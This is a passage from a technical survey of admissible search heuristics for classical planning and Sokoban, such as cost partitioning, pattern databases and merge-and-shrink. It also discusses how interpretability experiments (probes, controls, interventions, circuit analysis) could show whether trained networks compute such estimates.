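The sum is admissible because no action moves both boxes. The pattern with all three variables is the whole task, so it gives the true cost, but its table needs an entry for each of the 9 × 8 × 7 ways to place the player and the boxes on different squares.

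Cost partitioning, which Katz and Domshlak introduced in 2008, lets a planner add estimates admissibly even when patterns share actions. The planner makes several copies of the task and divides each action's cost among them, so that the shares total no more than the original. It then computes an admissible estimate in each copy and adds the results. The sum is admissible because any plan for the original task also solves every copy, and its costs in the copies total no more than its original cost. LM-cut's repeated subtractions are also a cost partitioning, with one landmark in each copy.

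In the corridor, one copy could use the pattern of the player and box A, and the other that of the player and box B. Every action moves the player left or right, so the planner can count leftward actions only in A's copy and rightward ones only in B's. At the start this gives 2 + 3 = 5, the same as the single-box patterns. But once A has reached its target and the player is on 3, the walk back also counts in B's copy. The estimate is then 5, which is correct, while the single-box patterns give only 3.

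However, no division of costs among smaller patterns can give an estimate above 5 at the start. The two pushes of A and three pushes of B contain a solution for every pattern that leaves out the player or a box, and the shares of their costs across all the copies add up to at most 5. The walk back becomes necessary only when the player and both boxes appear in the same abstraction.

A small pattern can recognise some dead ends that delete relaxation misses. In the earlier example where box A has to reach 6 with the player stuck on its right, h+ was 4, but the pattern of the player and box A gives infinity because the player can't occupy two squares at once.

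### Estimates made for Sokoban

Sokoban researchers usually count only pushes, not walking. By that count, the shortest solution in the corridor would take 5 pushes, and the sum of the single-box estimates would be exact. Ordinary levels are harder because the boxes are interchangeable, so the right target for each box isn't given in advance.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, estimated the number of pushes needed with a minimum-cost matching. Their program first computes how many pushes each box would need to reach each target if no other box were in the way. It then assigns every box to a different target so that the total is as low as possible. In their example with three boxes, counting the boxes that are off target gives 3, and adding each box's distance to its nearest target gives 5. The matching gives 14, because some boxes have to leave nearby targets to others. Pereira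 (2016) points out in *Solving Moving-Blocks Problems* that the matching's total is the exact cost of solving a simplified game in which several boxes and the player can share a square. Unlike delete relaxation, the matching never lets one box fill two targets or two boxes fill the same one.

On a standard set of 90 levels, matching gave estimates that averaged 30 pushes higher than the sum of nearest distances. Junghanns and Schaeffer calculated that this shrinks the search by a factor of more than 10^15. Even so, IDA* with matching solved none of the levels with a limit of a billion nodes. The levels have 6 to 34 boxes, and their best known solutions need up to several hundred pushes.

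Two corrections bring the estimate closer to the true number of pushes. The first accounts for where the player can walk. In one of Junghanns and Schaeffer's examples, a box three squares from its target needs seven pushes, because the player must first push it away to get round to the other side. The second adds two pushes when neighbouring boxes block each other and one has to be pushed aside. The distances for a single box also reveal dead squares, from which a box can't reach any target. Ignoring pushes onto these squares cut the number of moves to consider by about 20%.

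Pattern databases can capture more of the conflicts between boxes, but they work best with a fixed goal for each pattern. Pereira, Ritt and Buriol (2015), in *Optimal Sokoban solving using pattern databases with specific domain knowledge*, found such a goal partway through the level. Many levels have a "cut square" that all boxes from one area must cross to reach the targets. Their heuristic has two parts:

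- For boxes that still have to cross, a pattern database gives the cost of bringing a small group of them to the cut square, including conflicts within the group. The program divides the boxes into groups and adds the costs.
- For the rest of the way, the program treats these boxes as if they were all on the cut square and matches them, along with the remaining boxes, to targets.

Together with a better rule for choosing between states with equal f, this raised the number of levels solved optimally from 10 to 20. Pereira, Holte and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Heuristic and Tie-Breaking for Optimally Solving Sokoban*, extended it to several cut squares and solved 28. Their first attempt made the estimate worse. In one level, they computed the first part of the sum with all four boxes going through the same cut square, but the second part with two boxes coming through each cut square. The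 result was 25, below the 27 from plain matching. When they required both parts to use the same assignment, the estimate rose to 31, the true cost.

Estimates can still be far too low when many boxes interact. For level 1 of the standard set, the improved heuristic gives 97 pushes, which is exact. For level 50 it gives 100, but the best solution known at the time needed 370. By then, programs that didn't guarantee optimal solutions had solved 86 of the 90 levels.

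### Abstractions that keep part of every variable

A projection keeps or drops each variable entirely, while merge-and-shrink, developed by Helmert, Haslum and Hoffmann, can keep some information about all of them. It starts with one small graph for each variable, showing how actions change that variable's value. It then repeatedly replaces two graphs with their product, whose states are pairs of states, one from each graph. If a product would be too large, the method first merges some states. When only one graph is left, distances in it are the estimates. Their quality depends on which graphs the method combines and which states it merges, and Pereira describes finding better rules for these choices as an open problem.

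Cartesian abstraction, which Seipp and Helmert introduced in 2013, adds detail only where it is needed. Each abstract state allows a set of values for each variable. The planner starts with a single abstract state that allows every value of every variable. It finds an optimal abstract plan, tries it in the real task, and splits an abstract state wherever the plan fails.

In the corridor, the first abstract plan is empty because the only abstract state counts as a goal. It fails because box A isn't on 2, so the planner can separate the states with A on 2 from all others. The next abstract plan could be a single push of A from 3 to 2. This fails because A is on 4, so the planner splits off the states with A on 3. A later plan may fail because the player is in the wrong place, and the planner adds the player's position to the abstraction only then. The planner keeps refining until it finds a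 real plan or reaches its limit on time or memory.

### How the families compare in theory

Helmert and Domshlak compared the families by asking whether a planner could convert an estimate from one family into an estimate from another without lowering it, in time polynomial in the size of the task. Each conversion applies to a single state and may add several estimates together using cost partitioning. They considered only landmarks that a planner can verify in the delete-relaxed task.

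Sums of h-max estimates and sums of landmark estimates are equally strong, as long as h-max is finite. The proof of this led to LM-cut. Neither kind of sum can exceed h+.

Merge-and-shrink is strictly stronger than both. For any landmark, one abstract state can hold every state whose facts are all reachable in the relaxed task without the landmark's actions, and a second can hold all other states. The start is in the first, every goal state is in the second, and only the landmark's actions lead from the first to the second, so the abstract distance is at least the lowest cost among those actions. Merge-and-shrink can build this two-state abstraction efficiently. Abstraction estimates can also exceed h+, which no landmark estimate of this kind can do.

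Pattern databases give higher estimates than landmarks on some problems and lower estimates on others. They can exceed h+, as in the corridor, where the full pattern gives 7 and h+ is 5. Now suppose a door opens with any one of n keys, where fetching a key costs 1 and using it is free. The cheapest plan costs 1, and the landmark "fetch some key" gives exactly that estimate. A pattern that leaves out any key gives 0, because the action that uses that key no longer requires having it. A table for all the keys would need at least 2^n entries, so no pattern database of reasonable size gives the right answer when n is large.

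These proofs show that good abstractions exist, but building a new one for every state would take too long. In the 2009 experiments, A* solved 314 tasks with merge-and-shrink and 450 with LM-cut.

### Abstraction planners in 2026

More recent tests favour abstractions. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) ran several optimal planners on 1,170 tasks from 13 domains, with five minutes of computing time per task. The planner Scorpion solved 272 tasks with its recommended set of abstractions and 209 with LM-cut, while search without a useful heuristic solved 166. Scorpion combines its abstractions by saturated cost partitioning, which takes them in some order, gives each one only as much of every action's cost as is required to preserve its estimates, and passes the rest to the next.

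LeanPlan solved 348 of the tasks. For each domain, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic program in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and then proved the program admissible. The proof shows that the heuristic is 0 in every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Any plan must bring the estimate down to 0, and its actions can lower the estimate by at most their total cost, so the estimate can't start above that total. This took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain on average.

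LeanPlan had an advantage because its heuristics were written for particular domains, whereas Scorpion builds its abstractions from the task description alone. Much of LeanPlan's lead came from Spanner, where it solved 72 tasks to Scorpion's 30. Its heuristic for that domain recognises dead ends that arise when a worker leaves too many tools behind. In the other domains combined, LeanPlan solved 276 tasks to Scorpion's 242.

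Sokoban was one of the domains where Scorpion's abstractions did better, solving 31 tasks to LeanPlan's 30. In this version every step costs 1 and each box has its own target. LeanPlan's heuristic is the higher of two estimates. The first is the total number of pushes the boxes would need if each were on its own, plus the shortest walk to a place from which the player can push some box. The second is the highest cost, including walking, of bringing any single box to its target with all other boxes removed. In the corridor the first gives 5 and the second gives 3, so the heuristic leaves out the walk back, as h+ does. Scorpion expanded fewer states on most of the Sokoban tasks, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that its abstractions capture some of the ways boxes obstruct one another.

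## What would show that a network computes one of these estimates

A planner's source code shows which heuristic it uses, but a trained network consists only of weights and activations. Only experiments can settle whether it computes something like h+ or a pattern database. They can show a match at four levels, each a stronger claim than the one before:

1. The network's output tracks the heuristic. Its value head, or its ranking of moves, rises and falls with the heuristic across many states.
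2. Some quantity inside the network encodes the heuristic, so a probe can read it.
3. Changing that quantity changes the network's behaviour in the way the heuristic predicts.
4. The network arrives at the quantity by the same steps as the planner's algorithm.

### What each level adds

Comparing outputs is the easiest test, and it can rule a heuristic out. A network that overestimates the true cost in even one state can't be computing an admissible heuristic exactly. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) reports that DeepCubeA, a network that guides a search for solutions to Rubik's Cube, does overestimate, so it can't be an exact copy of a pattern database. A good match is weaker evidence, because very different computations can produce the same numbers.

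A probe may recover information that the rest of a system does not use. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a case in a simulated world of two rooms. A simple probe recovered the agent's position from a network's activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but the planner that relied on those activations used a distance measure that didn't consistently rise with the true distance.

Even exact distances may make little difference to behaviour. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues described the goal to agents in simulated mazes by its exact shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks. With one training method, these agents averaged 48% success over five tasks, compared with 51% for agents given learned approximations. When the researchers corrupted the distances in one large maze until faraway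 goals tended to be ranked in reverse order, success fell by only 5 or 6 percentage points.

A causal test therefore has to change the estimate and make a more specific prediction than "damage makes play worse". If a network chooses between two pushes by comparing estimates of 5 and 6, adding 2 to the lower one should reverse the choice, and adding half a unit should not. A probe that can read a quantity may still be a poor guide for changing it. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect the Sokoban agent by editing its planned movements, edits based on a probe worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for direct edits to the channels. They attribute such gaps to probes that also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan.

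The heuristics also compute their values in different orders. H-max and h-add spread costs outward from the current state in rounds, so the cost of a fact four actions away should not be readable before the fourth round. After a similar forward pass, FF works backward from the goal and selects particular actions. A pattern database also starts from the goal, but it covers every abstract state, including box positions unrelated to the current state. A network that worked this way would hold distances even for squares without a box.

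*Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023) analyses message-passing networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its numbers from those of its neighbours. Given a graph with a node for every fact and action, these networks can in theory imitate h-max and h-add, but they can't learn h+ or h* for all planning tasks, or even approximate them. This doesn't rule out a network learning h+ or h* on boards of one small size, but it makes h-max and h-add, which are computed round by round, more natural candidates for what a network computes.

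### Good heuristics resemble one another

The main difficulty is that good heuristics all correlate with h*, and therefore with each other. All the estimates tend to be high when boxes are far from their targets, and they fall as the level gets closer to being solved. A probe trained to predict h+ might succeed because the network instead encodes h*, a matching of boxes to targets, or just how much of the level is left.

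Ordinary levels may offer few chances to tell the candidate heuristics apart. Pereira and colleagues list the values that two of their pattern-database heuristics, one with a single cut square and one with two, give to the starting positions of the 90 standard levels. The values are identical in 67 of them. A high correlation with either heuristic over thousands of such positions would be almost no evidence of which one a network had learned, so an experimenter has to look for states where their values differ.

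The two-box corridor provides one such pair of states. After a first push of box A, h* is 6, and after a first push of box B, it is 7, but h+ is 5 in both states. A quantity that equals h+ should therefore be the same in the two states, and one that equals h* should differ. The test can be run on the networks' boards because the solution never uses square 1 and the remaining eight squares just fit.

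The corridor level can't distinguish h+ from every other heuristic. Summing each box's distance to its target, as single-box patterns or a matching would, also gives the two states the same value. Distinguishing a matching from a relaxation requires a different kind of level.

### Two boxes and one target along a wall

A box against the outer wall can only slide along it, because pushing it away would require the player to stand inside the wall. If two boxes are against the same wall and only one target is along that wall, the level can't be solved.

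In one example, an open 8×8 floor has two boxes and two targets, and the goal is to get every box onto a target. The targets are at row 1, column 4 and row 7, column 7, counting rows from the top. Box A starts at row 1, column 2, and box B starts at row 2, column 7. Only pushes count toward the length of a solution.

Box A needs two pushes to reach the top target and can never reach the lower one. Box B needs four pushes to the top target or five to the lower one. The only solution sends A to the top target and B to the lower one, at a cost of 7. The player can now push B up into the top row or down towards the lower target:

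| | Before the push | After pushing B up | After pushing B down |
|---|---|---|---|
| h* | 7 | infinite | 6 |
| One-to-one matching | 7 | infinite | 6 |
| h+ | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum of single-box patterns | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The relaxation and the single-box patterns both allow the two boxes to share the top target, so both estimates fall when B moves up. A greedy search using either estimate would make the losing push. Once both boxes are in the top row, every one-to-one assignment pairs one box with a target it can't reach, so the matching's total is infinite. The Sokoban program JSoko calls this situation a "bipartite deadlock", after the kind of matching algorithm that detects it.

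If the goal were worded to require a box on every target, h+ would also be infinite after the upward push, because neither box could reach the lower target. This difference between wordings usually disappears in levels with four boxes, like those the networks play. With two more boxes and two more targets in the middle of the floor, a single relaxed box can fill two targets, so h+ is finite under either wording.

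A network's value head can't output infinity, but if the network computes such an estimate, its predicted return should fall steeply once the reward for finishing the level is out of reach. Not pushing B up would be weaker evidence, because the network might only have learned to keep boxes away from walls. Moving the lower target to column 6 of the top row would test for that, because pushing B up then becomes the right move, and a network that only keeps boxes away from walls should still avoid that move.

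A network that passes both versions isn't following a plain relaxation or single-box distances. It might be using a matching, a pattern that contains both boxes, or the true cost. It might also have no cost estimate and simply reserve each target for the first box whose route reaches it. The corridor can rule out some of these, since the true cost includes the walk back and a matching leaves it out.

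### What the weights can store

A pattern database is a table, and a network is unlikely to hold one for Sokoban in its weights. In most puzzles the goal is fixed, so one table serves every starting position. But Pereira, Ritt and Buriol (2013), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Sokoban Using Instance Dependent Pattern Databases*, point out that each Sokoban level has its own state space. They therefore had to build a new database for each level, which stores the cost of bringing two boxes to an entrance square for every position of the player.

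The DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied was trained on 900,000 levels and solves many others whose layouts were not in the training set. A table of distances for the training levels would not cover these new layouts, and a table for every possible layout would be too large, because the inner 8×8 area allows up to 2^64 patterns of wall and floor. If the network estimates distances, its weights must therefore contain a procedure that computes them from each level's walls.

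Small local patterns are an exception, because they recur in many levels. Junghanns and Schaeffer used a precomputed search of all arrangements of walls and boxes in a 4×5 region to recognise deadlocks in any level. A network could store a similar table, which would catch a box in a corner or a 2×2 block but could miss two boxes at opposite ends of a wall.

Rubik's Cube is different because every scramble has the same moves and the same goal. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, trained a network to reproduce the pattern database for the cube's eight corner pieces. The table takes up 44 megabytes and the network 1.89. The network matched the table's average value of 8.76 and overestimated only about three states in ten million, while an ordinary compressed table of the network's size averaged 6.84. Because the network is 23 times smaller than the full table,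 it must use regularities in the distances rather than list them.

A chessboard is also fixed. A chess network could not store a value for every position, but its weights could store facts such as how many moves a knight needs between any two squares of an empty board. Distance-like information in a chess network would therefore be weaker evidence of computation at decision time than the same information in a Sokoban network.

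### Controls for probes

A probe can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read parts of speech from a language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more powerful one, so the more powerful probe's high score is much weaker evidence about the language model.

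Two other baselines address the same worry. In one, the probe is trained on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. In the other, it is trained on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture. The second matters for convolutional networks because they pass information from one square to the next even with random weights. Limiting the probe's input also helps. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes had 160 parameters and read the activations at a single square, so they couldn't trace a route around walls themselves.

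Without such baselines, a probe can be badly misleading. In one large maze, Sakib and colleagues could predict distances with a score of at least 0.997 whether they used a learned representation, the goal's raw coordinates, or a random transformation of those coordinates. Because the maze never changed, a probe given the goal's location could learn the map itself. A Sokoban probe should therefore be tested on wall layouts absent from its own training data. Sakib and colleagues instead used a fixed formula that adds the agent's distance to a landmark and the landmark's distance to the goal, then takes the lowest total over all landmarks.

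Probes for whole plans also need to predict all the moves at once. A probe that predicted them one by one could use its earlier answers to work out the later ones, and would then be doing some of the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a probe that predicts a whole route at once.

Experimenters could adapt a control from language-model research to the problem of correlated heuristics, which none of the above solves. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could score well by detecting only how early in a chain of reasoning an activation occurred. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves only the labels' relationship to position. For planning, an experimenter could shuffle the h+ labels among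 states with the same h*. A probe that detected only h* would do just as well on the shuffled labels.

### What the competing views predict

No published experiment appears to have tested a network's internals against h+, FF or a pattern database. The nearest work is on other questions. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained their network to copy a pattern database, so its agreement with the table was intended. The networks in *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics* (2017) received FF's value as an input and learned to correct it. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) compared distances between text embeddings with optimal plan costs for 21,003 state-goal pairs. It found that the embeddings' geometry doesn't encode plan cost, but it didn't test relaxed costs.

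The interpretability papers compare networks with search in general. Bush and colleagues liken the Sokoban agent's method to parallel bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues look for four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing among plans. Neither comparison specifies what number the network should assign to a given state.

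Four views of what the networks compute do lead to different expectations:

| View | What a probe should find | Corridor and wall levels | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed distance estimates | A number for each option that equals its relaxed cost | No preference in the corridor under h+, or B first under h-add; the losing push at the wall | The choice flips when one option's number passes the other's |
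| A plan built directly | The squares and directions of a particular route, perhaps with no total cost | Depends on which route forms first and on whether two routes can end at one target | Redrawing part of the route changes the moves along it |
| Short look-ahead with rules of thumb | The next few moves and familiar board patterns | Correct if the consequences appear within a few moves or a known pattern covers them | Changing a represented future move changes the present one, but only a few moves ahead |
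| Task-specific methods | Quantities that matter only in that kind of task, such as dead ends in a maze | Correct only where the method's assumptions hold | Disabling one step causes the particular errors that step normally prevents |

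## The view that networks relearn relaxed distance estimates

Planners compute the h-max and h-add heuristics by repeatedly updating the cost of each fact from the costs of its neighbours. A message-passing network works in much the same way, but each node of its graph holds a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single cost. A recurrent convolutional network like the DRC does something similar on a grid, where the neighbours are nearby squares.

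If such a network has to predict the distance to a goal, training could reduce its errors by making each node's vector act roughly like a cost and each update roughly like a round of h-add. That is the main reason to expect relaxed distance estimates inside trained networks. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were building networks to guide planners, not trying to explain the Sokoban or chess networks.

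### A network that runs on the relaxed task

Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux came closest to building this idea into a network. Their network, STRIPS-HGN, presented in *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks*, takes the delete-relaxed task as input in the form of a hypergraph (a graph whose links can join more than two nodes). Each fact is a node, and each action is a link from its preconditions to the facts it adds. The network receives two bits for each fact, indicating whether it is true now and whether it is a goal. For each action, it receives the cost and the numbers of preconditions and add effects.

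After converting these inputs to vectors, the network repeats the same update ten times:

1. Each action gets a new vector, computed from its old one and those of its preconditions and add effects.
2. Each fact gets a new vector, computed from its old one and the sum of the vectors of all actions that add it.
3. The network combines the totals over all facts and all actions into one vector, and a decoder turns this into a cost estimate.

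The first two steps have the same structure as a round of h-add. Information passes from an action's preconditions to its effects but never back, so nothing in the network corresponds to FF's backward pass. With ten updates, information can also travel along chains of at most ten actions.

An ordinary planner supplied the training examples, which were states from optimal plans labelled with h*. Most training sets had only 50 to 200 examples. Training penalised errors in the estimate after each of the ten updates, to encourage good estimates as early as possible.

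In the 2019 tests, each heuristic guided A* for up to five minutes per problem. The figures for STRIPS-HGN are averages over ten trained networks:

| Problems solved | h-max | h-add | LM-cut | STRIPS-HGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban with two boxes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Ferry | 36% | 100% | 47% | 77% |
| Blocksworld | 68% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Gripper | 59% | 59% | 41% | 69% |
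| Zenotravel | 55% | 100% | 82% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, not seen in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

STRIPS-HGN solved more problems than LM-cut in Ferry and Gripper, and fewer in Sokoban, Zenotravel and the unseen version of Blocksworld. These results depend heavily on speed, since the network took 10 to 20 milliseconds per estimate. Search with no heuristic solved 71% of the Gripper problems, slightly more than STRIPS-HGN, although it expanded far more states.

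The last row is the most interesting for the view that networks relearn relaxed estimates. These networks had trained only on Zenotravel, where planes fly passengers between cities, and Gripper, where a robot carries balls. In Blocksworld they still expanded fewer states than h-max. Knowledge about planes or balls doesn't help with stacking blocks, so the networks probably learned something general about how costs spread through a hypergraph. But Shen and colleagues did not look inside the networks, and considered it infeasible to work out exactly what the networks compute.

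A network with a relaxed input also doesn't necessarily output a relaxed estimate. In the corridor with two boxes, h+ is 5 and h* is 7. The hypergraph leaves out delete effects, but in Sokoban they are easy to predict from the rest of the action, because a push always removes the player and the box from the squares they were on. A network trained on h* for Sokoban levels could therefore learn to count the walk back. It would fail only where two tasks share a hypergraph but differ in what their actions delete.

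Training can also produce a much cruder heuristic, as an earlier attempt shows. *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics* (2017) trained linear models and small neural networks on 3,956 states from three domains. One version received only simple features, such as the number of variables and the number of unachieved goals. In the transport domain, searches using the resulting heuristics visited the same numbers of states as searches using plain goal counting, which solved slightly more problems because it was faster.

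### What message passing can and cannot express

In *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning*, Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan proved which classical heuristics a message-passing network can compute. They showed that it can approximate h-max and h-add. For any round limit L, value limit B and error tolerance, a single set of weights brings the network's output within the tolerance of the heuristic's value on every task where the ordinary computation finishes in L rounds and gives a value of at most B. The theorem applies to grounded graphs, which have a node for every individual fact and action. It does not show that training will find these weights.

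For h+ and h*, by contrast, they proved that some pairs of tasks have different values but must get the same output from a message-passing network, whatever its weights. Suppose, for example, that there are six tools and six jobs, each job can be done with either of two tools, and each tool is suitable for two jobs. Fetching a tool and doing a job each cost 1.

- In the first task, the jobs link the tools in a single ring of six. Job 1 needs tool 1 or 2, job 2 needs tool 2 or 3, and so on, back to tool 1. Fetching every other tool is enough, so the cheapest plan costs 3 + 6 = 9.
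- In the second task, they form two separate rings of three. Each ring needs two tools, so the cheapest plan costs 4 + 6 = 10.

Nothing in these tasks needs deleting, so h+ and h* are equal. Every tool, job and action has the same kinds of neighbours in both tasks, and so do its neighbours, and so on. Each round of message passing therefore produces the same vectors in both. h-max is 2 and h-add is 12 in both tasks, so these simpler heuristics don't distinguish them either. With k copies of each task side by side, the costs become 9k and 10k, so the network's error on at least one of them grows without limit as k increases. Chen and colleagues proved that no message-passing network on their graphs can keep its error for h+ or h* below a fixed bound on all tasks.

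*Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains* (Horčík and Šír, 2024) describes the limit in terms of logic. Graph networks can't distinguish two graphs that satisfy the same sentences of C2, a logic that allows counting but only two variables. C2 can express that every tool is suitable for exactly two jobs. It can't express that there are three tools of which every two share a job, because that takes three variables, and this is how the second task differs from the first. *Return to Tradition* (2024) shows that, on one common encoding of planning tasks, graph networks can distinguish exactly the same tasks as the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure, which involves no learning. The procedure gives each node a label that depends on the labels around it, repeats this a few times, and counts how often each label occurs.

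These theorems cover all possible tasks at once, but h* may be easy to express within a single domain. In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) found that the features their networks learned corresponded closely to those needed to express the optimal value function exactly. The limits also do not carry over directly to the DRC, because a convolutional network treats the square to the left differently from the square above, whereas a message-passing network treats all neighbours of the same kind alike.

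The experiments of Chen and colleagues also give some reason to doubt this view. Besides the grounded graphs, they tested a lifted graph, which represents each type of action once instead of listing every individual action. They proved that a network on this graph can't compute h-max or h-add. Yet among networks trained for one domain at a time, those using the lifted graph did best overall. These networks solved 62 of 90 Blocksworld problems, while those using the better of the two grounded graphs solved 6 and FF solved 19. In Spanner, they solved 60 of 90, while FF and the networks using grounded graphs solved none.

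Chen and colleagues explain that in some domains, counting the true facts of each type is enough to compute h*, and only the lifted graph labels facts by type. The most successful networks therefore probably learned a domain-specific count rather than a relaxed distance. In Sokoban, where no such count works, the lifted networks solved only 34 of 90 problems, while FF solved all 90 and search without a heuristic solved 74. Later work found a similar gap between theory and practice. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) ranks grounded graphs above comparable lifted ones in expressive power. But when *State Encodings for GNN-Based Lifted Planners* (2025) compared lifted encodings, the smallest did best, partly because it was fast to evaluate.

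### A distance circuit with ten connections

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) searches graph networks trained on textbook algorithms for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a network's behaviour. The method estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference between the outputs for a normal and a corrupted input. It then joins the highest-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

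Their first network predicted the shortest distance from a source to other nodes in a graph. It had two layers, enough for two rounds of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, and each layer took a minimum over a node's neighbours. They trained it on a few graphs of up to six nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 200. A circuit of ten of the network's 18,240 connections performed about as well as the full network. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545 (a sum of relative errors over the nodes within two steps of the source), compared with 0.0578 for the full network. Without the circuit, the error rose to about 21,871.

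The network already performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the circuit responsible was then much larger than its final ten connections. Those ten worked on their own only after about 3,000 rounds, because the training also penalised large weights and gradually removed unnecessary connections.

This is direct evidence that training can produce an algorithm that spreads distances outward in rounds, but the design made that outcome almost certain. Nerem and colleagues had already proved in 2025 that a network of this kind, trained on these graphs with this penalty, must implement Bellman–Ford. The task also can't distinguish between the classical heuristics, because h-max, h-add, h+ and h* all equal the shortest distance when the only problem is to find a route through a graph. They differ when an action needs several facts at once or destroys something that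 a later action needs, and neither happens in this task.

A second network learned to predict both distances and whether a node could be reached. It had no separate circuit for reachability, which is usually computed with breadth-first search. It multiplied its internal distance value by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, which in effect counts a node as reachable if the distance value is below about 9. The network was right about every node in the test set, so its outputs did not reveal this shortcut. A probe for reachability would also have succeeded, and a researcher might have concluded that the network was running a search.

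### Looking inside networks trained for planning

In *Explainability Insights to Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Neural Networks for Classical Planning* (2024), Urbanovská and Komenda studied networks much closer in form to the DRC. The same small recurrent network runs on every square of a grid and exchanges information with its neighbours for 10, 20 or 30 rounds. They trained the networks on optimal solution lengths for two puzzles. One was a planning version of Tetris, in which the player slides and turns blocks until all are in the bottom half of the board. The other was Rush Hour, in which cars have to move aside to let a red car out. The training rewarded ranking states correctly by distance more than predicting the distances accurately.

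Greedy best-first search guided by the networks solved 46% to 62% of 50 larger Tetris problems, compared with 98% when guided by h-max, h-add or FF. On 50 larger Rush Hour problems, it solved 76% to 94% with the networks, 94% to 98% with the classical heuristics, and 96% without guidance.

To see what the networks had learned, Urbanovská and Komenda made levels in which a single piece had to slide up to 30 steps in a straight line. On such levels, h-max equals the true distance, so a network that computed h-max would rank every position correctly. In Tetris, the estimates followed a repeating pattern and were mostly in the right order only very close to the goal. The best Rush Hour network ranked positions fairly well up to 11 steps from the goal and became unreliable after that. That is roughly the limit to expect from its ten rounds if distance information spreads one square per round,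 but another Rush Hour network with ten rounds did well only at about six or seven steps. The study examined outputs, not activations, and the test levels were much longer than the training boards, so it can't show how the networks arrived at their estimates.

Language models offer a different kind of evidence because they aren't given a relaxed task or a distance to predict. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write complete plans for Blocksworld and a delivery domain. Most versions solved nearly all new problems of the size they had trained on. The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step, appended every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes on the activations to tell valid actions from invalid ones. The probes were almost perfect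 from the middle layers onward.

The models' own output probabilities were a much poorer guide. Models trained on optimal plans ranked all valid actions above all invalid ones in only about 9% of cases, compared with about 81% for models trained on random sequences of valid actions. Probes for individual facts detected perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but did badly at detecting which block was on top of which. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because facts about which block is on another are rarely true, which makes the probes harder to train.

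An action is valid if its preconditions hold. FF uses this information to build its first layer, but exact search and methods that only avoid illegal moves require it too, so the result doesn't favour relaxed estimates over other explanations. Encoding validity isn't sufficient for planning either. On Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks, more than in training, the validity probes still worked well, but the models trained on ordinary random sequences never reached the goal. Emami and colleagues did not probe for distances or change activations to see whether the plans would change.

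### Learned heuristics in 2026

Learned heuristics are now strong enough that their form matters in practice. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained graph networks without solutions from another planner. Their system, GSP, runs weighted A*, which multiplies the heuristic by a constant greater than 1 to rely on it more. The network supplies the heuristic by predicting how many steps would remain after each available action. It then learns from the states the search visited, including any solutions and dead ends, so it guides the next search better.

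On 1,000 Sokoban levels of the size the DRC plays, 10×10 squares with four boxes, the results were:

| Method | Levels solved | Average plan length | Average states expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP, best-looking move without search | 681 | 33.7 | 34 |
| GSP with weighted A* | 1,000 | 36.0 | 207 |
| GSP with weighted A*, 32 states at a time | 1,000 | 32.5 | 972 |
| DeepCubeA | 1,000 | 32.9 | 1,050 |
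| LAMA, a classical planner | 1,000 | 51.6 | 3,150 |

GSP's network receives the current facts, the goal facts and a list of the available actions, but no description of what the actions do, so it gets no relaxed structure. If its outputs were something like h-add, they should be comparable between states, because h-add measures every state on the same scale. Aichmüller and colleagues found that scores for different states are comparable in training but become hard to compare on larger problems, although the network still ranks the actions within one state well. In Blocksworld, the network was trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks and tested on 90 problems with up to 488. Taking the top-ranked action each time solved all 90, while weighted A*, which has to compare states, solved 79% within its limits. The huge number of available actions also slowed the search, so poor comparisons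 explain only part of the difference.

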